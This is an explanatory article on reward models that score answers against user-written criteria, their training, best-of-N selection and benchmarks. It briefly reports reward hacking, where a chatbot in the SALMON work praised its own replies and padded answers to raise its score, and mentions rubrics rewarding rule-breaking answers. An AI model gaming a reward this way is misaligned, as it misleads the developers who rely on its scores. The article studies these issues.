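# Reasoning reward models with custom written criteria: scoring candidates and choosing the best of N

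## How a written criterion becomes a score and a choice

A reward model scores answers. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these scores to train other models to produce high-scoring answers and to choose among answers that a model has already produced. The first reward models for chatbots gave only a number. In 2023 researchers began to publish versions that read a user's own description of a good answer, and in 2025 they published many that reason at length in writing before giving a score. With such a model, a user can describe a good answer in a sentence or two, generate a dozen candidates, and keep the one that scores highest. Whether that answer is better than the others depends on how closely the scores match the quality the user had in mind.

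### Kinds of reward model

Formally, a reward model is a function $r(x, y)$ that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a real number. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) requires only that, for a fixed prompt, answers with higher values are preferable to answers with lower ones. This definition doesn't cover answers to different prompts, so a poem that scores 7 isn't necessarily better than a piece of tax advice that scores 6.

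A scalar reward model outputs the number directly. Its builders usually take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a part that produces a single value, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, explain. They then often train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big),$$

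where $y^{+}$ is the preferred answer, $y^{-}$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. Only the difference counts, so the training does not fix what a score of, say, 2.3 means by itself.

A generative reward model keeps the word-predicting part and writes its judgment as text, from which a short program extracts the score. Researchers call any language model in this role a judge, even if it wasn't trained for the task. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "reasoning reward model" in *RM-R1* for a generative reward model that reasons at length before giving its verdict. They object that scalar models are opaque and that earlier generative models often reasoned too superficially to judge reliably.

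A written evaluation of a few hundred words takes far longer to generate than a single number, but repeating it is useful. A scalar model returns the same value for the same answer every time, while a generative model can produce several different evaluations. The user can then add up their scores, which is called voting.

Reward models also differ in how many answers they handle at once. Pointwise scoring gives each answer its own number. Pairwise scoring compares two answers and picks the better one. For instance, *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) limits its input to exactly two answers to leave more room for reasoning. Finding the best of $N$ answers this way requires a tournament. A knockout takes $N-1$ comparisons, and a full round robin takes $N(N-1)/2$, which is 6 for four candidates and 120 for sixteen. Listwise scoring ranks the whole list in one pass. Some models combine these approaches.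 DeepSeek-GRM, for example, reads all the candidates in one prompt but gives each its own score from 1 to 10.

The choice between scoring answers and comparing them in pairs depends partly on convenience and partly on accuracy. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, cite evidence that language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they score them. But a pairwise verdict doesn't show how far apart the answers are or whether all the candidates are poor.

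### Why open-ended tasks need stated criteria

Some tasks need no reward model, because a program can compare the answer to a sum with the known result or run a piece of code against a set of tests. Most requests to a chatbot can't be checked this way. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents DeepSeek-GRM, points out that the standards in general domains are more varied and complex, and that there is often no reference answer.

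The right standard also depends on the use. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a customer service chatbot, where brevity may matter most, with a research assistant, where detail may matter most. The same two answers could therefore deserve opposite rankings in the two settings. A scalar model trained on one set of comparisons has one ranking built in, and changing it requires new comparisons and retraining. Comparisons also record which answer won but not why, and many public datasets do not document the annotators' criteria. If the preferred answers happen to be longer, the model may learn to reward length.

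A criterion is a natural-language statement of what a good answer does, which makes the standard explicit. A rubric is a set of criteria, sometimes with weights or a description of each score level. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational testing and distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A grader gives one overall judgment with a holistic rubric, a score on each of several dimensions with an analytic rubric, and a yes or no on each of many small points with an atomic rubric.

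*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a checkable answer as the special case of a rubric with one criterion, that the answer matches the known result. With a longer or vaguer rubric, a person or a model must decide whether the answer meets each criterion. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this as a drawback of extending rewards to open-ended tasks, because the result comes to depend strongly on the quality of the verifier.

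### A short history

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic replaced human labels of harmful answers with about ten written principles and a small number of examples. A language model was given a prompt, two answers and a principle, and picked the answer that fitted the principle better. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human judgments of helpfulness. The reward model did not take the principles as input, so changing one required new labels and retraining.

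Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, moved the principles into the reward model's input, so that changing their wording could change the scores without retraining. The model still returned only a number. The chatbot they were training had found ways to raise its score without giving better answers, a problem known as reward hacking. It praised its own replies, offered general advice instead of solutions, and added needless lessons. The researchers wrote one extra principle against each habit and report that this worked markedly well.

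*Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) added written feedback, which its model produces before the score. The user supplies a rubric that describes the criterion and each score from 1 to 5, along with a reference answer that would deserve a 5. The criteria can be quite specific, such as whether a reply is formal enough to send to one's boss.

The reasoning reward models of 2025 write longer evaluations than earlier models did and rely on reinforcement learning to improve them. Several also write their own criteria. RM-R1 first classifies the task. For mathematics or code, it solves the problem itself and compares the answers with its solution; for conversation, it drafts a weighted rubric and explains the weights. DeepSeek-GRM starts from a few general criteria in its prompt and adds specific ones for each question. RewardAnything instead takes its principle from the user, as SALMON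 and Prometheus do, and returns both scores and a ranking for a list of answers.

### The procedure, with an invented example

Suppose the owner of a small online shop wants a language model to draft replies to complaints. The shop, complaint, replies and scores below are all invented.

The owner begins with the criterion. A good reply, in the owner's view, does two things: it tells the customer what the shop will do next and by what date, and it acknowledges the inconvenience in a single sentence. The owner then describes the scale and, as an option, adds a scored example, an answer with its correct score, to show where the numbers lie. Next, a language model generates $N$ candidate replies to the complaint, with enough randomness that they differ. Here $N$ is 4. All of this goes into one prompt for the reward model:

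```
Score each candidate reply to the customer's message.

CRITERION
A good reply
(a) tells the customer what the shop will do next and by
    what date, and
(b) acknowledges the inconvenience in one sentence, no more.

Each reply gets a whole-number score from 1 to 10. A reply scores 10 if it meets both parts of the criterion in full, 5 if it meets one part and misses the other, and 1 if it meets neither. The numbers in between are for replies that partly meet a part.

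In one scored example, the message is "The lamp I bought came with a cracked shade," and the reply is "We are sorry about the shade." The reply gets a score of 5 because it apologizes in one sentence but offers no next step.

MESSAGE
I ordered a kettle nine days ago and it still isn't here.
What is going on?

CANDIDATES
1. We are sorry your kettle is late. We have asked the courier
   to trace the parcel and will write when we know more.
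2. We are sorry about the delay. We will post a replacement
   tomorrow, and it should reach you a few days later.
3. We are sorry about the delay. We know how annoying it is to
   wait in for a parcel. We will refund you in full by Friday.
4. Delivery times are estimates. Please check the tracking page.

OUTPUT
First compare each candidate with (a) and (b) in writing.
Then, on the last line, give the four scores in order,
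separated by commas.
```

The evaluation comes before the score so that it can influence the score. A language model writes one word after another, and each word can depend only on the words before it. The fixed last line lets a program find the scores. Kim and colleagues similarly put a set marker between the feedback and the score, because without it their model's output tended to break down.

In the example, the reward model returns these judgments:

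| Candidate | Written evaluation, in brief | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One sentence of apology; a next step, but no date | 6 |
| 2 | One sentence of apology; a next step, but a vague arrival date | 8 |
| 3 | A next step with a date; two sentences about the inconvenience | 8 |
| 4 | No apology; sends the customer to the tracking page | 3 |

Best-of-$N$ selection draws candidates $y_1, \ldots, y_N$, computes each score $r(x, y_i)$, and then returns the candidate with the highest score. Candidates 2 and 3 tie for the highest score, so the rule does not choose between them. A program that breaks the tie at random will offer the customer a new kettle half the time and a refund the other half, even though these outcomes differ for both the customer and the shop.

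Ties are common because the scale is coarse. On a ten-point scale, any eleven candidates must include at least two with the same score, though not necessarily the top score. In its benchmark tests, the DeepSeek team shuffled the answers before taking the highest-scoring one, which amounts to choosing at random among those tied for the top score. When Kim and colleagues used Prometheus to compare two answers, they broke ties by scoring both again with some randomness until one won. Neither method adds much information about which answer is better. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of generated images, notes that several samples can share the top reward and still differ in measured quality.

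Voting adds information but requires more computation. With $k$ evaluations, the total can range from $k$ to $10k$, which gives a finer scale. If two more evaluations gave candidate 2 scores of 10 and 9, and candidate 3 scores of 8 and 7, the totals would be 27 and 23, breaking the tie.

The owner could also ask for a separate yes or no on each part. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) combines such verdicts into a weighted average,

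$$s(x, y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $a_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. With equal weights and a strict reading, candidate 2 meets both parts and scores 1, candidates 1 and 3 score 0.5, and candidate 4 scores 0. Now candidate 2 wins outright. The replies and the criterion are the same as before, and only the way of turning judgments into numbers has changed. This format is not finer in general, though: two yes-or-no verdicts with equal weights allow only three possible scores.

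### Where the choice can depart from the intention

The criterion may misstate what the user wants. Perhaps the owner would much rather replace a kettle than lose a sale, or only a manager can approve refunds. The criterion mentions neither point, so a model that applies it perfectly has no reason to mark candidate 3 down. Model-written rubrics can fail in the same way. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that a rubric that omits an important requirement can produce a misleading score even when the feedback reads fluently. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) found that automatically generated rubrics can score answers that break a task's rules above honest ones.

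The model may also misapply a criterion that correctly expresses what the user meant. Part (a) requires the date of the shop's next step, and candidate 2 meets this requirement by stating that the shop will post the kettle tomorrow. The model still took off two points for a vague arrival date, though the criterion doesn't mention arrival dates. Without that mistake, candidate 2 would have scored 10 and there would have been no tie.

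The DeepSeek paper reports a similar real case. A user asked for current cryptocurrency prices. One answer explained how to look them up, and the other gave a table of figures. DeepSeek-GRM wrote six weighted criteria. By its own analysis, the second answer did well on criteria worth 45 percent of the weight and the first on criteria worth 35 percent, with the remaining 20 percent shared. But it scored the first answer 7 and the second 5. The benchmark's label favoured the second answer, and the researchers attributed the error to the model being unable to check whether prices are current. The label also calls for some caution, because the example does not show that the prices in the table were right. A reference label only approximates intended quality, and the researchers themselves disagreed with some of the benchmark's labels when they examined a sample of DeepSeek-GRM's errors.

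Finally, choosing the highest score favours candidates that the model has overrated as well as good ones. For example, a model might score a set of equally good replies and give each one, independently and with probability 0.1, two points too many. A reply picked at random is then overrated 10 percent of the time. The top scorer among four is overrated whenever at least one of the four is, which happens with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34 percent. With 50 candidates, the probability is above 99 percent. This does no harm when the replies are equally good, but when they differ, an overrated reply can displace a better one, and a larger $N$ gives the model more chances to overrate something. The top score keeps rising on average as $N$ grows, whether or not the quality of the chosen reply does.

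## How three reward models were built to use criteria

A language model accepts a criterion in its prompt even if no one has trained it to apply one. What a reward model does with a user's criterion depends largely on which judgments its developers rewarded in training. Three designs from 2025 differ in how they handle criteria. In April, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University presented DeepSeek-GRM, which writes most of its criteria itself. In June, Peking University, two other universities and the WeChat AI group presented RewardAnything, which takes its criterion from the user. In September, *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presented the chipmaker Nvidia's Flexible Principles models, which turn a criterion into a yes-or-no question.

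DeepSeek-GRM, RewardAnything and one of the two Nvidia models learned through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The reward model writes several evaluations of the same input. A program compares each evaluation with a label and gives it a training reward $\hat r_i$, which is separate from the scores that the evaluation gives to the answers. Each evaluation then gets an advantage,

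$$\hat A_i = \frac{\hat r_i - \text{mean}(\hat r)}{\text{std}(\hat r)},$$

and the update makes the text of evaluations with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely. If three of four evaluations earn +1 and the fourth earns −1, the advantages are about 0.58 for each of the three and −1.73 for the fourth. If all four earn the same reward, no evaluation stands out and the example has nothing to teach. Developers therefore tend to remove questions that a model always gets right.

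### DeepSeek-GRM: the model writes the criteria

Liu and colleagues start from a formula in which the criteria, which they call principles, are an input:

$$C \sim r_\theta\big(x, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{n}, \{p_j\}_{j=1}^{m}\big), \qquad \{S_i\}_{i=1}^{n} = f_{\text{extract}}(C).$$

Given a prompt $x$, $n$ answers and $m$ principles, a model with parameters $\theta$ writes a critique $C$. A program then extracts each answer's score $S_i$, a whole number from 1 to 10, from the critique. The sign $\sim$ means that the critique is randomly sampled.

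The researchers then let the same model write the principles before the critique:

$$\{p_j\}_{j=1}^{m} \sim p_\theta\big(x, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{n}\big).$$

They made this change after a small trial in which OpenAI's GPT-4o did no better with principles it had written itself, but did do better with the subset that had led to the correct verdict. Good principles helped, but they were difficult to produce. The principles depend on the answers as well as the question, so different lists of candidates for the same question can lead to different principles.

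The training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, has two stages. The first, rejective fine-tuning, teaches the format by imitation. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote three evaluations for each question and its set of answers. The researchers kept only the evaluations that scored the answer labelled best above all the others. They also discarded questions on which all three evaluations were right, since these were too easy.

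For the remaining questions, which the earlier model rarely judged correctly, the researchers used hinted sampling. The prompt also reveals which answer is best, the model writes one evaluation, and the researchers keep it if its scores agree with the hint. This recovers difficult examples but somewhat lowers their quality. Liu and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes took shortcuts in these evaluations, especially on reasoning tasks, as might be expected when it is given the answer. The final set for this stage held 186,000 sampled evaluations and about 1.07 million general instruction examples. The researchers used it to train Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters.

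The second stage is reinforcement learning on 237,000 examples. The model writes its principles, critique and scores, and the whole text earns

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the answer labelled best scores strictly above every other,} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the first of three answers is labelled the best. Scores of 10, 3 and 2 earn a reward of +1, and so do scores of 7, 6 and 1. Scores of 8, 8 and 2 earn −1, because a tie counts as a failure. The order of the losing answers and the size of the winner's lead make no difference. This suits best-of-$N$ selection, which needs only the winner, but it does not directly train the model to reserve a 9 for excellent answers. For lists of answers, the meaning of a 9 comes from the scale in the prompt and from the first stage of training. The data also included single answers to checkable questions, labelled 1 if correct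 and 0 if incorrect. For these, the score had to equal the label.

Training makes a set of principles more likely if the evaluation that follows it picks the right winner. The reward does not score the principles themselves. The labels came from DeepSeek's internal data and from public collections, such as UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2-Preference for general preferences and MATH for mathematics. The model therefore learned to write principles that reproduce those labels, which is more useful to someone whose taste is close to the annotators' than to someone with an unusual standard.

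GRPO penalizes the model for drifting away from its starting point, and Liu and colleagues needed the largest of the four penalty settings they tried. With a weaker penalty, the model's judgments collapsed on some categories of question and became biased toward others. The team also trained a scalar "meta" reward model to estimate whether a finished evaluation is correct, so that a user who samples many evaluations can drop the lowest-scoring ones before voting.

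### RewardAnything: the user writes the criterion

Yu and colleagues train their model to compute a score $S(P, Q, X_i)$ for each answer $X_i$ to a prompt $Q$, where $P$ is a principle in ordinary language. They wrote 200 principles by hand and grouped them under content, structure, tone, logic and style. One example is a preference for clear and concise language without jargon. They used 150 principles for training and kept the other 50 for a benchmark, to test the model on principles it had not seen.

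Existing preference data lacked labels that change with the principle, so the researchers paired principles with prompts from a public dataset and had various language models write the answers. Four more language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the principle and ranked all the answers.

An algorithm merges the four judges' opinions. It searches each judge's ranking for the longest chain of answers in which enough judges, for instance three of the four, score each answer at least as high as the next, then keeps the longest of these chains. Yu and colleagues describe agreement on every pair in the chain, but their published pseudocode compares only neighbours, which guarantees less agreement. If judges 1, 2 and 3 put answer A at or above B, and judges 2, 3 and 4 put B at or above C, only judges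 2 and 3 are certain to put A at or above C. The pseudocode also moves every answer outside the chain to the end of the ranking, even one that a judge placed first, and copies all the scores from a single judge. People checked the benchmark's labels but not the ones used for training.

This process produced about 4,000 training examples, each with a list of answers. Breaking the lists into pairs would give 173,000 comparisons. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with the training reward

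$$\hat r = 0.15\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.85\, r_{\text{accuracy}}.$$

The format part checks whether the output contains some substantive reasoning, can be parsed by a program, includes both scores and a ranking, covers the candidates, and gives scores that agree with the ranking. An evaluation with perfect format and an accuracy of 0.6 receives $0.15 + 0.51 = 0.66$.

The accuracy part combines four measures, whereas DeepSeek's is just +1 or −1. One measure penalizes a reversed pair in proportion to the gap between the answers' true scores. In an example from Yu and colleagues, three answers have true scores of 5, 2 and 1. Swapping the first two is a serious mistake, while swapping the last two hardly matters. Kendall's $\tau$, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is the same for both swaps, because each reverses one pair of three and gives $\tau = (2-1)/3 = 1/3$. The weighted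 penalty is larger for the first swap, where the score gap is 3, than for the second, where it is 1. The other three measures give partial credit for scores near the label, compare the spread of the scores with that of the labels, and reward agreement on the overall ranking and the top answers. RewardAnything is therefore trained to match the scores as well as pick the winner, although the target scores reflect how another language model uses the scale.

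The shop owner from the earlier example can score a whole list of answers with one call to the accompanying Python package. Its single function takes a principle, a prompt and the answers, hides the answers' names, shuffles them, and returns scores, a ranking and the reasoning. Long lists may be a problem because training capped the input at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, including the principle and all the candidates. That is ample for a few short replies to customers, but ten long reports would far exceed the input lengths used in training.

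The prompt also includes fixed instructions alongside the user's principle. Under these, a 5 requires both perfect adherence to the principle and excellent quality, and the model must put the principle above general preferences but not endorse harmful content. Yu and colleagues give an example of the effect, in which the principle calls for gentle teasing and a user asks how best to steal a PlayStation. One answer opens playfully and then lists tools for stealing the console. RewardAnything gives it 2 out of 5, partly because it encourages theft, which the principle doesn't mention.

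In the same example, the model gives a humourless refusal a score of 1, lower than the answer with the tools, but ranks the refusal above that answer. This does not change the winner, but the training reward for consistency evidently did not remove every contradiction between scores and ranking. Developers who use this model should decide in advance whether to rely on the scores or the ranking.

### Flexible Principles: one yes-or-no question at a time

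Wang and colleagues wanted labels from people. They started with HelpSteer3-Feedback, a dataset of 40,821 prompts, each with two answers and up to three paragraphs of written feedback on each answer. More than 7,000 annotators wrote the feedback. A typical paragraph might praise corrected code but complain that it lacks inline comments. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, turned each paragraph into short principles with verdicts, such as "includes inline comments: no", and quoted the passage supporting each verdict.

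This gave 1.2 million principles, most of which the researchers discarded. They removed those whose quotation didn't match the paragraph (2.2 percent), those about overall helpfulness, and those that an answer met only partially (13.8 percent). By far the strictest filter required agreement among annotators. To match principles that were worded differently, the researchers represented each one as a vector, a list of numbers that captures its meaning. They kept a principle only if every other annotator of that answer had raised something similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.8. About 100,000 principles survived, or 33,000 after merging the three annotators' versions. This filter protects the model from one person's odd remarks, but it also removes sound observations that only one person made.

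To check the extraction, three volunteers compared 126 principles with the original comments. A majority supported both the principle and its yes-or-no answer in 88.9 percent of cases, but the three agreed with one another only moderately.

Of the 1,414 distinct principles that survived, 55 percent are a single word, such as "clarity", and 35 percent have three words, such as "clarity of guidance". Fewer than one in a thousand has more than five words. The shop owner's criterion is very different because it has two parts and a condition about a date. The models may still handle it, since they start from language models that can follow long instructions, but little in the training data suggests that they will.

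Given a prompt, an answer and a principle, a Flexible Principles model predicts whether the answer satisfies the principle. The score is

$$r = \log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No}).$$

If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.9 and No 0.1, the score is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. At 0.6 and 0.4 it is about 0.4, and at equal probabilities it is zero. Two answers that both deserve a Yes can still receive different scores, so ties become rare. A negative score means the model gives No a higher probability than Yes, so if every candidate's score is negative, none of them meets the principle in the model's judgment. The scores of a scalar model trained on comparisons can't show this because they have no fixed zero.

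A higher score means that a yes is more probable, not necessarily that the answer is better. The training labels record only whether an answer meets the principle, so a plainly concise reply and an ideally concise one get the same label. Wang and colleagues chose yes/no labels because, they argue, people can agree more easily on whether an answer is concise than on whether it deserves a 3 or a 4 for conciseness.

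Because the models take one principle at a time, the shop owner would ask about each part of the criterion separately and then have to combine the results. The way of combining them can change the winner, as these invented probabilities for two of the earlier replies show:

| Reply | p(Yes), next step with a date | p(Yes), one sentence of apology | Two scores | Sum | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
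| 2 (replacement) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.73 and 1.39 | 3.12 | 1.39 |
| 3 (refund) | 0.99 | 0.30 | 4.60 and −0.85 | 3.75 | −0.85 |

Reply 3 probably fails the apology part, but it has the higher sum because it almost certainly passes the date part. Comparing replies by the lower of their two scores selects reply 2 instead, and this is closer to what the owner means if both parts are requirements.

Nvidia built two versions. The scalar one, based on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, produces its verdict as a single token with no reasoning. The other, based on Qwen3-32B, reasons step by step and ends with a line that gives its final judgment, from which a program computes the same difference in log-probability. The scalar version takes less than 0.1 second per task and the reasoning version more than 10 seconds. Checking sixteen candidates against two principles requires 32 questions. Run one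 after another, at the same speed as Nvidia's tasks, these would take about three seconds with the scalar version and over five minutes with the reasoning version. Training took 24 hours on a machine with eight H100 chips for the scalar version and 512 hours for the reasoning version. The reasoning version did better on two benchmarks that mostly concern correctness but worse on Nvidia's own benchmark of specific principles.

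The software that ran the reasoning version reported probabilities for only the twenty most likely next tokens. If Yes or No was missing from that list, Wang and colleagues set the reward to −50 to discourage extreme probabilities. Read literally, this rule also gives −50 to an answer for which Yes is so likely that No drops off the list. Anyone who reuses the code to pick the best candidate would need to handle that case separately, because otherwise the answer with the most probable Yes could rank last.

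Wang and colleagues call Nvidia's fast version the first scalar reward model that lets users specify principles, but SALMON already allowed this in 2023. Yu and colleagues point out that SALMON's developers did not release its reward model, so Nvidia's may be the first that others can readily use.

### What a user can change

| | DeepSeek-GRM | RewardAnything | Flexible Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
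| Source of the criteria | The model, starting from four general criteria in the prompt | The user | The user |
| Criteria in training | Written anew for each question | Handwritten instructions | Mostly one to three words |
| Basis of the labels | Which answer a dataset prefers | How well answers follow the principle, according to language models | Whether an answer meets the principle, according to human comments |
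| Answers per call | Whole list | Whole list | One |
| Score for each answer | Whole number from 1 to 10 | Whole number from 1 to 5, plus a ranking | Any number; above zero means yes |

Users can edit the criteria in DeepSeek-GRM's default prompt, so the DeepSeek column is open to dispute. Wang and colleagues write that users "cannot specify or swap in custom principles" when they run the model, but Liu and colleagues' starting formula and default prompt both have a place for such principles. The prompt contains four handwritten criteria (instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance), each with a description of what earns 9 to 10 points, 6 to 8, and so on. It then asks the model to add criteria specific to the question, with weights.

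The handwritten part influences the output at least sometimes. In one published evaluation of two pieces of code, DeepSeek-GRM writes four criteria of its own, giving correctness 40 percent of the weight, and then scores each answer on each of the four general criteria before stating an overall score. Liu and colleagues also ran the trained model with the filtered principles from their GPT-4o trial instead of letting it write its own. Agreement with the labels fell by 1.3 percentage points on each of two test sets.

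So substitution is possible, and Nvidia's statement is too strong. But the experiment doesn't show that DeepSeek-GRM would follow an arbitrary criterion. The filter had kept only principles that led to the benchmark's preferred answer, so they agreed with the model's training. The experiment didn't test a criterion that conflicts with common preferences, such as choosing the shorter answer where most annotators prefer the longer one. DeepSeek-GRM was trained with one correct winner for each list of answers, whatever principles it wrote, whereas the correct verdict in the other two models' training depended on the principle. Someone who wants to use DeepSeek-GRM with a custom criterion should at least replace the four general criteria, delete the request for additional ones, and check the results on a few answers where the custom criterion conflicts with common preferences.

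### Changes in 2026

Models that write their own criteria can apply a different standard from one answer to the next, and their written evaluations may have little connection to their verdicts. Later designs address both weaknesses.

When a model scores each answer in a separate call and writes new criteria each time, it may judge the answers by different standards. One answer might lose points for tone while another is not judged on tone at all. The model in *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) first writes criteria from the question alone, then applies the same criteria to every candidate. It scores each criterion, may adjust for something the criteria missed, and gives a total from 0 to 10 in half points. The researchers found that scoring in tenths often produced scores with little basis in the evaluation.

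The split also allows a separate training reward for the criteria. For each question, the model writes four sets of criteria and uses each set to evaluate the preferred answer twice and the rejected answer twice. A set's reward is the share of the four pairwise comparisons in which the preferred answer scores higher. If the preferred answer scores 8 and 7 and the rejected one scores 7 and 6.5, the preferred answer wins three comparisons and ties one, so the criteria get a reward of 0.75. Each evaluation also gets its own reward. The preferred answer's 8 beats both rejected scores and gets 1, while its 7 beats only one and gets 0.5. DeepSeek-GRM uses a single reward for the whole text, which can't distinguish bad criteria from good criteria applied badly.

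CE-RM has only 4 billion parameters and was trained with reinforcement learning on about 5,700 preference pairs, selected from a public set of 80,000. The criteria are a separate input to the second step, so a user could write them and skip the first step. But Hu and colleagues tested only criteria written by models, and their labels, like DeepSeek's, record a general preference.

The second weakness is in the reasoning that users read. A training reward that depends only on the final verdict gives the same score to a sound evaluation and to one that picks a winner first, perhaps because it is longer, and then favours it on every criterion. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, using reference evaluations that a language model had structured from human comments. When they trained a model only on final verdicts, its accuracy on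 those verdicts rose from 72.8 to 74.9 percent, but its accuracy on individual criteria fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. They did not test DeepSeek-GRM, but its reinforcement learning also rewards only the final scores. RewardAnything's training reward checks that reasoning is present but does not check whether it is correct.

Their own model, STEP-GRM, compares two answers. It writes a rubric, decides for each criterion whether answer A wins, answer B wins or they tie, and then names an overall winner. During training, a second model, which the researchers call a probe, judges the same two answers on one criterion at a time. It sees neither the rest of the rubric nor the overall verdict, and its parameters stay fixed. The training reward is

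$$\hat r = R_{\text{verdict}} + R_{\text{criteria}} + 0.2\, R_{\text{format}},$$

where $R_{\text{criteria}}$ is the share of criteria on which STEP-GRM and the probe agree. Suppose STEP-GRM favours answer A on all four of its criteria, and the probe returns A, B, a tie and A. Even if A is the right overall winner, $R_{\text{criteria}}$ is only 0.5.

A further training signal improves the choice of criteria. The model rereads its own evaluation with a high-quality reference rubric in the prompt, and the researchers measure how the probability of each token changes. Each token's weight in training is $\sigma(5\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the change in its log-probability. The weight is 0.97 for a token whose probability doubles and 0.03 for one whose probability halves, so training mainly reinforces the parts of the evaluation that the reference rubric supports.

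With both additions, accuracy reached 65.8 percent on individual criteria and 76.7 percent on the overall verdict. The written evaluation became more reliable, but about a third of its judgments on individual criteria still disagreed with the reference, so a user can't rely on it to tell which answer is better on a given criterion.

STEP-GRM gives users less control than any of the 2025 designs. Once trained, it takes only an instruction and two answers, with no designated place for a criterion. The probe would be more useful to someone with their own criterion, since it judges two answers by a single stated criterion, but Chen and colleagues use it only during training.

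## Benchmarks of how well models apply criteria they were not trained on

A user's own criterion rarely appears in a reward model's training data, so the model usually has to apply a criterion it wasn't trained on. Researchers test this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts, answers, criteria and reference labels. Accuracy is the share of a model's verdicts that match the labels. When each item is a pair of answers, random guessing gives about 50 percent accuracy.

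### RABench: new principles, labels from language models

Yu and colleagues built RABench around the 50 principles they kept out of RewardAnything's training. They took prompts from RewardBench, an older test of reward models that covers chat, reasoning and safety, and discarded its answers and labels. Ten language models wrote new answers, each instructed to follow the given principle. The labels came from the same four judges and merging algorithm as RewardAnything's training labels.

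Two human annotators then decided whether each merged ranking reflected the principle. They agreed in 89 percent of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is far below 0.89 here because the annotators approved most rankings, so they would often have agreed by chance. The two figures imply an approval rate of about 85 percent if both annotators approved at the same rate. The researchers kept the 1,002 rankings that both annotators approved, which contain 31,806 pairs of answers. Approving a finished ranking is a weaker check than producing one, since an annotator with no firm view on the middle of a long list can let it stand.

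RewardAnything, with 8 billion parameters, ordered 81.9 percent of the pairs correctly, close to GPT-4.1's 82.5 percent and well above the 71.3 percent of Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from. A version that the researchers trained and ran without any principles reached 67.4 percent, so RewardAnything does use principles that are new to it.

It is harder to tell how well RewardAnything uses the principles, because the labels favour some of the models tested, including RewardAnything. Three of the four models that set the labels (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also took the test, and each has an advantage where the labels match its own judgment. RewardAnything has a similar advantage because it was trained to reproduce the merged judgments of the same four models. If all four tend to treat headings as a sign of good structure, for example, the labels will reflect that tendency,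 and a model that has learned it will outscore one that follows the principle more closely.

Helping to set the labels did not guarantee a high score, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 72.8 percent, but this may have little to do with its judgment. For rankings without ties, the share $a$ of correctly ordered pairs and Kendall's $\tau$ are linked by

$$\tau = 2a - 1.$$

GPT-4.1's reported $\tau$ of 0.649 gives an accuracy $a$ of 82.5 percent, which matches its reported accuracy. Gemini's $\tau$ of 0.601 gives 80 percent, seven points above its reported accuracy, and Qwen3-8B's $\tau$ of 0.530 gives 76.5 percent, compared with a reported 71.3. Yu and colleagues do not discuss these gaps. They may come from output that a program could not read, if it was counted as wrong in the accuracy figure but left out of $\tau$. If so, part of RewardAnything's lead over Qwen3-8B comes from reliably finishing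 in the right format.

RABench is also easier because its answers came from ten models of differing ability. A stronger model tends to follow almost any principle better than a weaker one, so a judge can get many pairs right by recognizing which answer came from the stronger model. FsfairX, a scalar model trained on general preferences, scored 71.4 percent, level with Qwen3-8B. This shortcut helps less when choosing among several answers from one model.

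### PrincipleBench: human labels, familiar principles

Wang and colleagues built a test with human labels for Nvidia's Flexible Principles models. Annotators of an earlier Nvidia dataset had marked each answer for seven faults, such as repetition, irrelevant information or a reply in the wrong language. The researchers obtained these unpublished marks for prompts they had not used in training and reworded each fault as a principle, so that "contains repetitions" became "avoidance of repetition". They kept a mark only if all three annotators agreed, and a pair of answers only if one met the principle and the other did not. This left 487 pairs across general chat, science, code and 13 languages.

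Wang and colleagues ran the same models on PrincipleBench and on two benchmarks of correctness, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. All figures are percentages.

| Model | How it judges | PrincipleBench | RM-Bench, all | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible Principles, scalar | One answer, given a principle | 91.6 | 83.6 | 80.5 | 76.3 |
| Nvidia's ordinary scalar model | One answer, no principle | 89.5 | 78.5 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
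| Flexible Principles, reasoning | One answer, given a principle | 83.8 | 86.2 | 83.4 | 81.4 |
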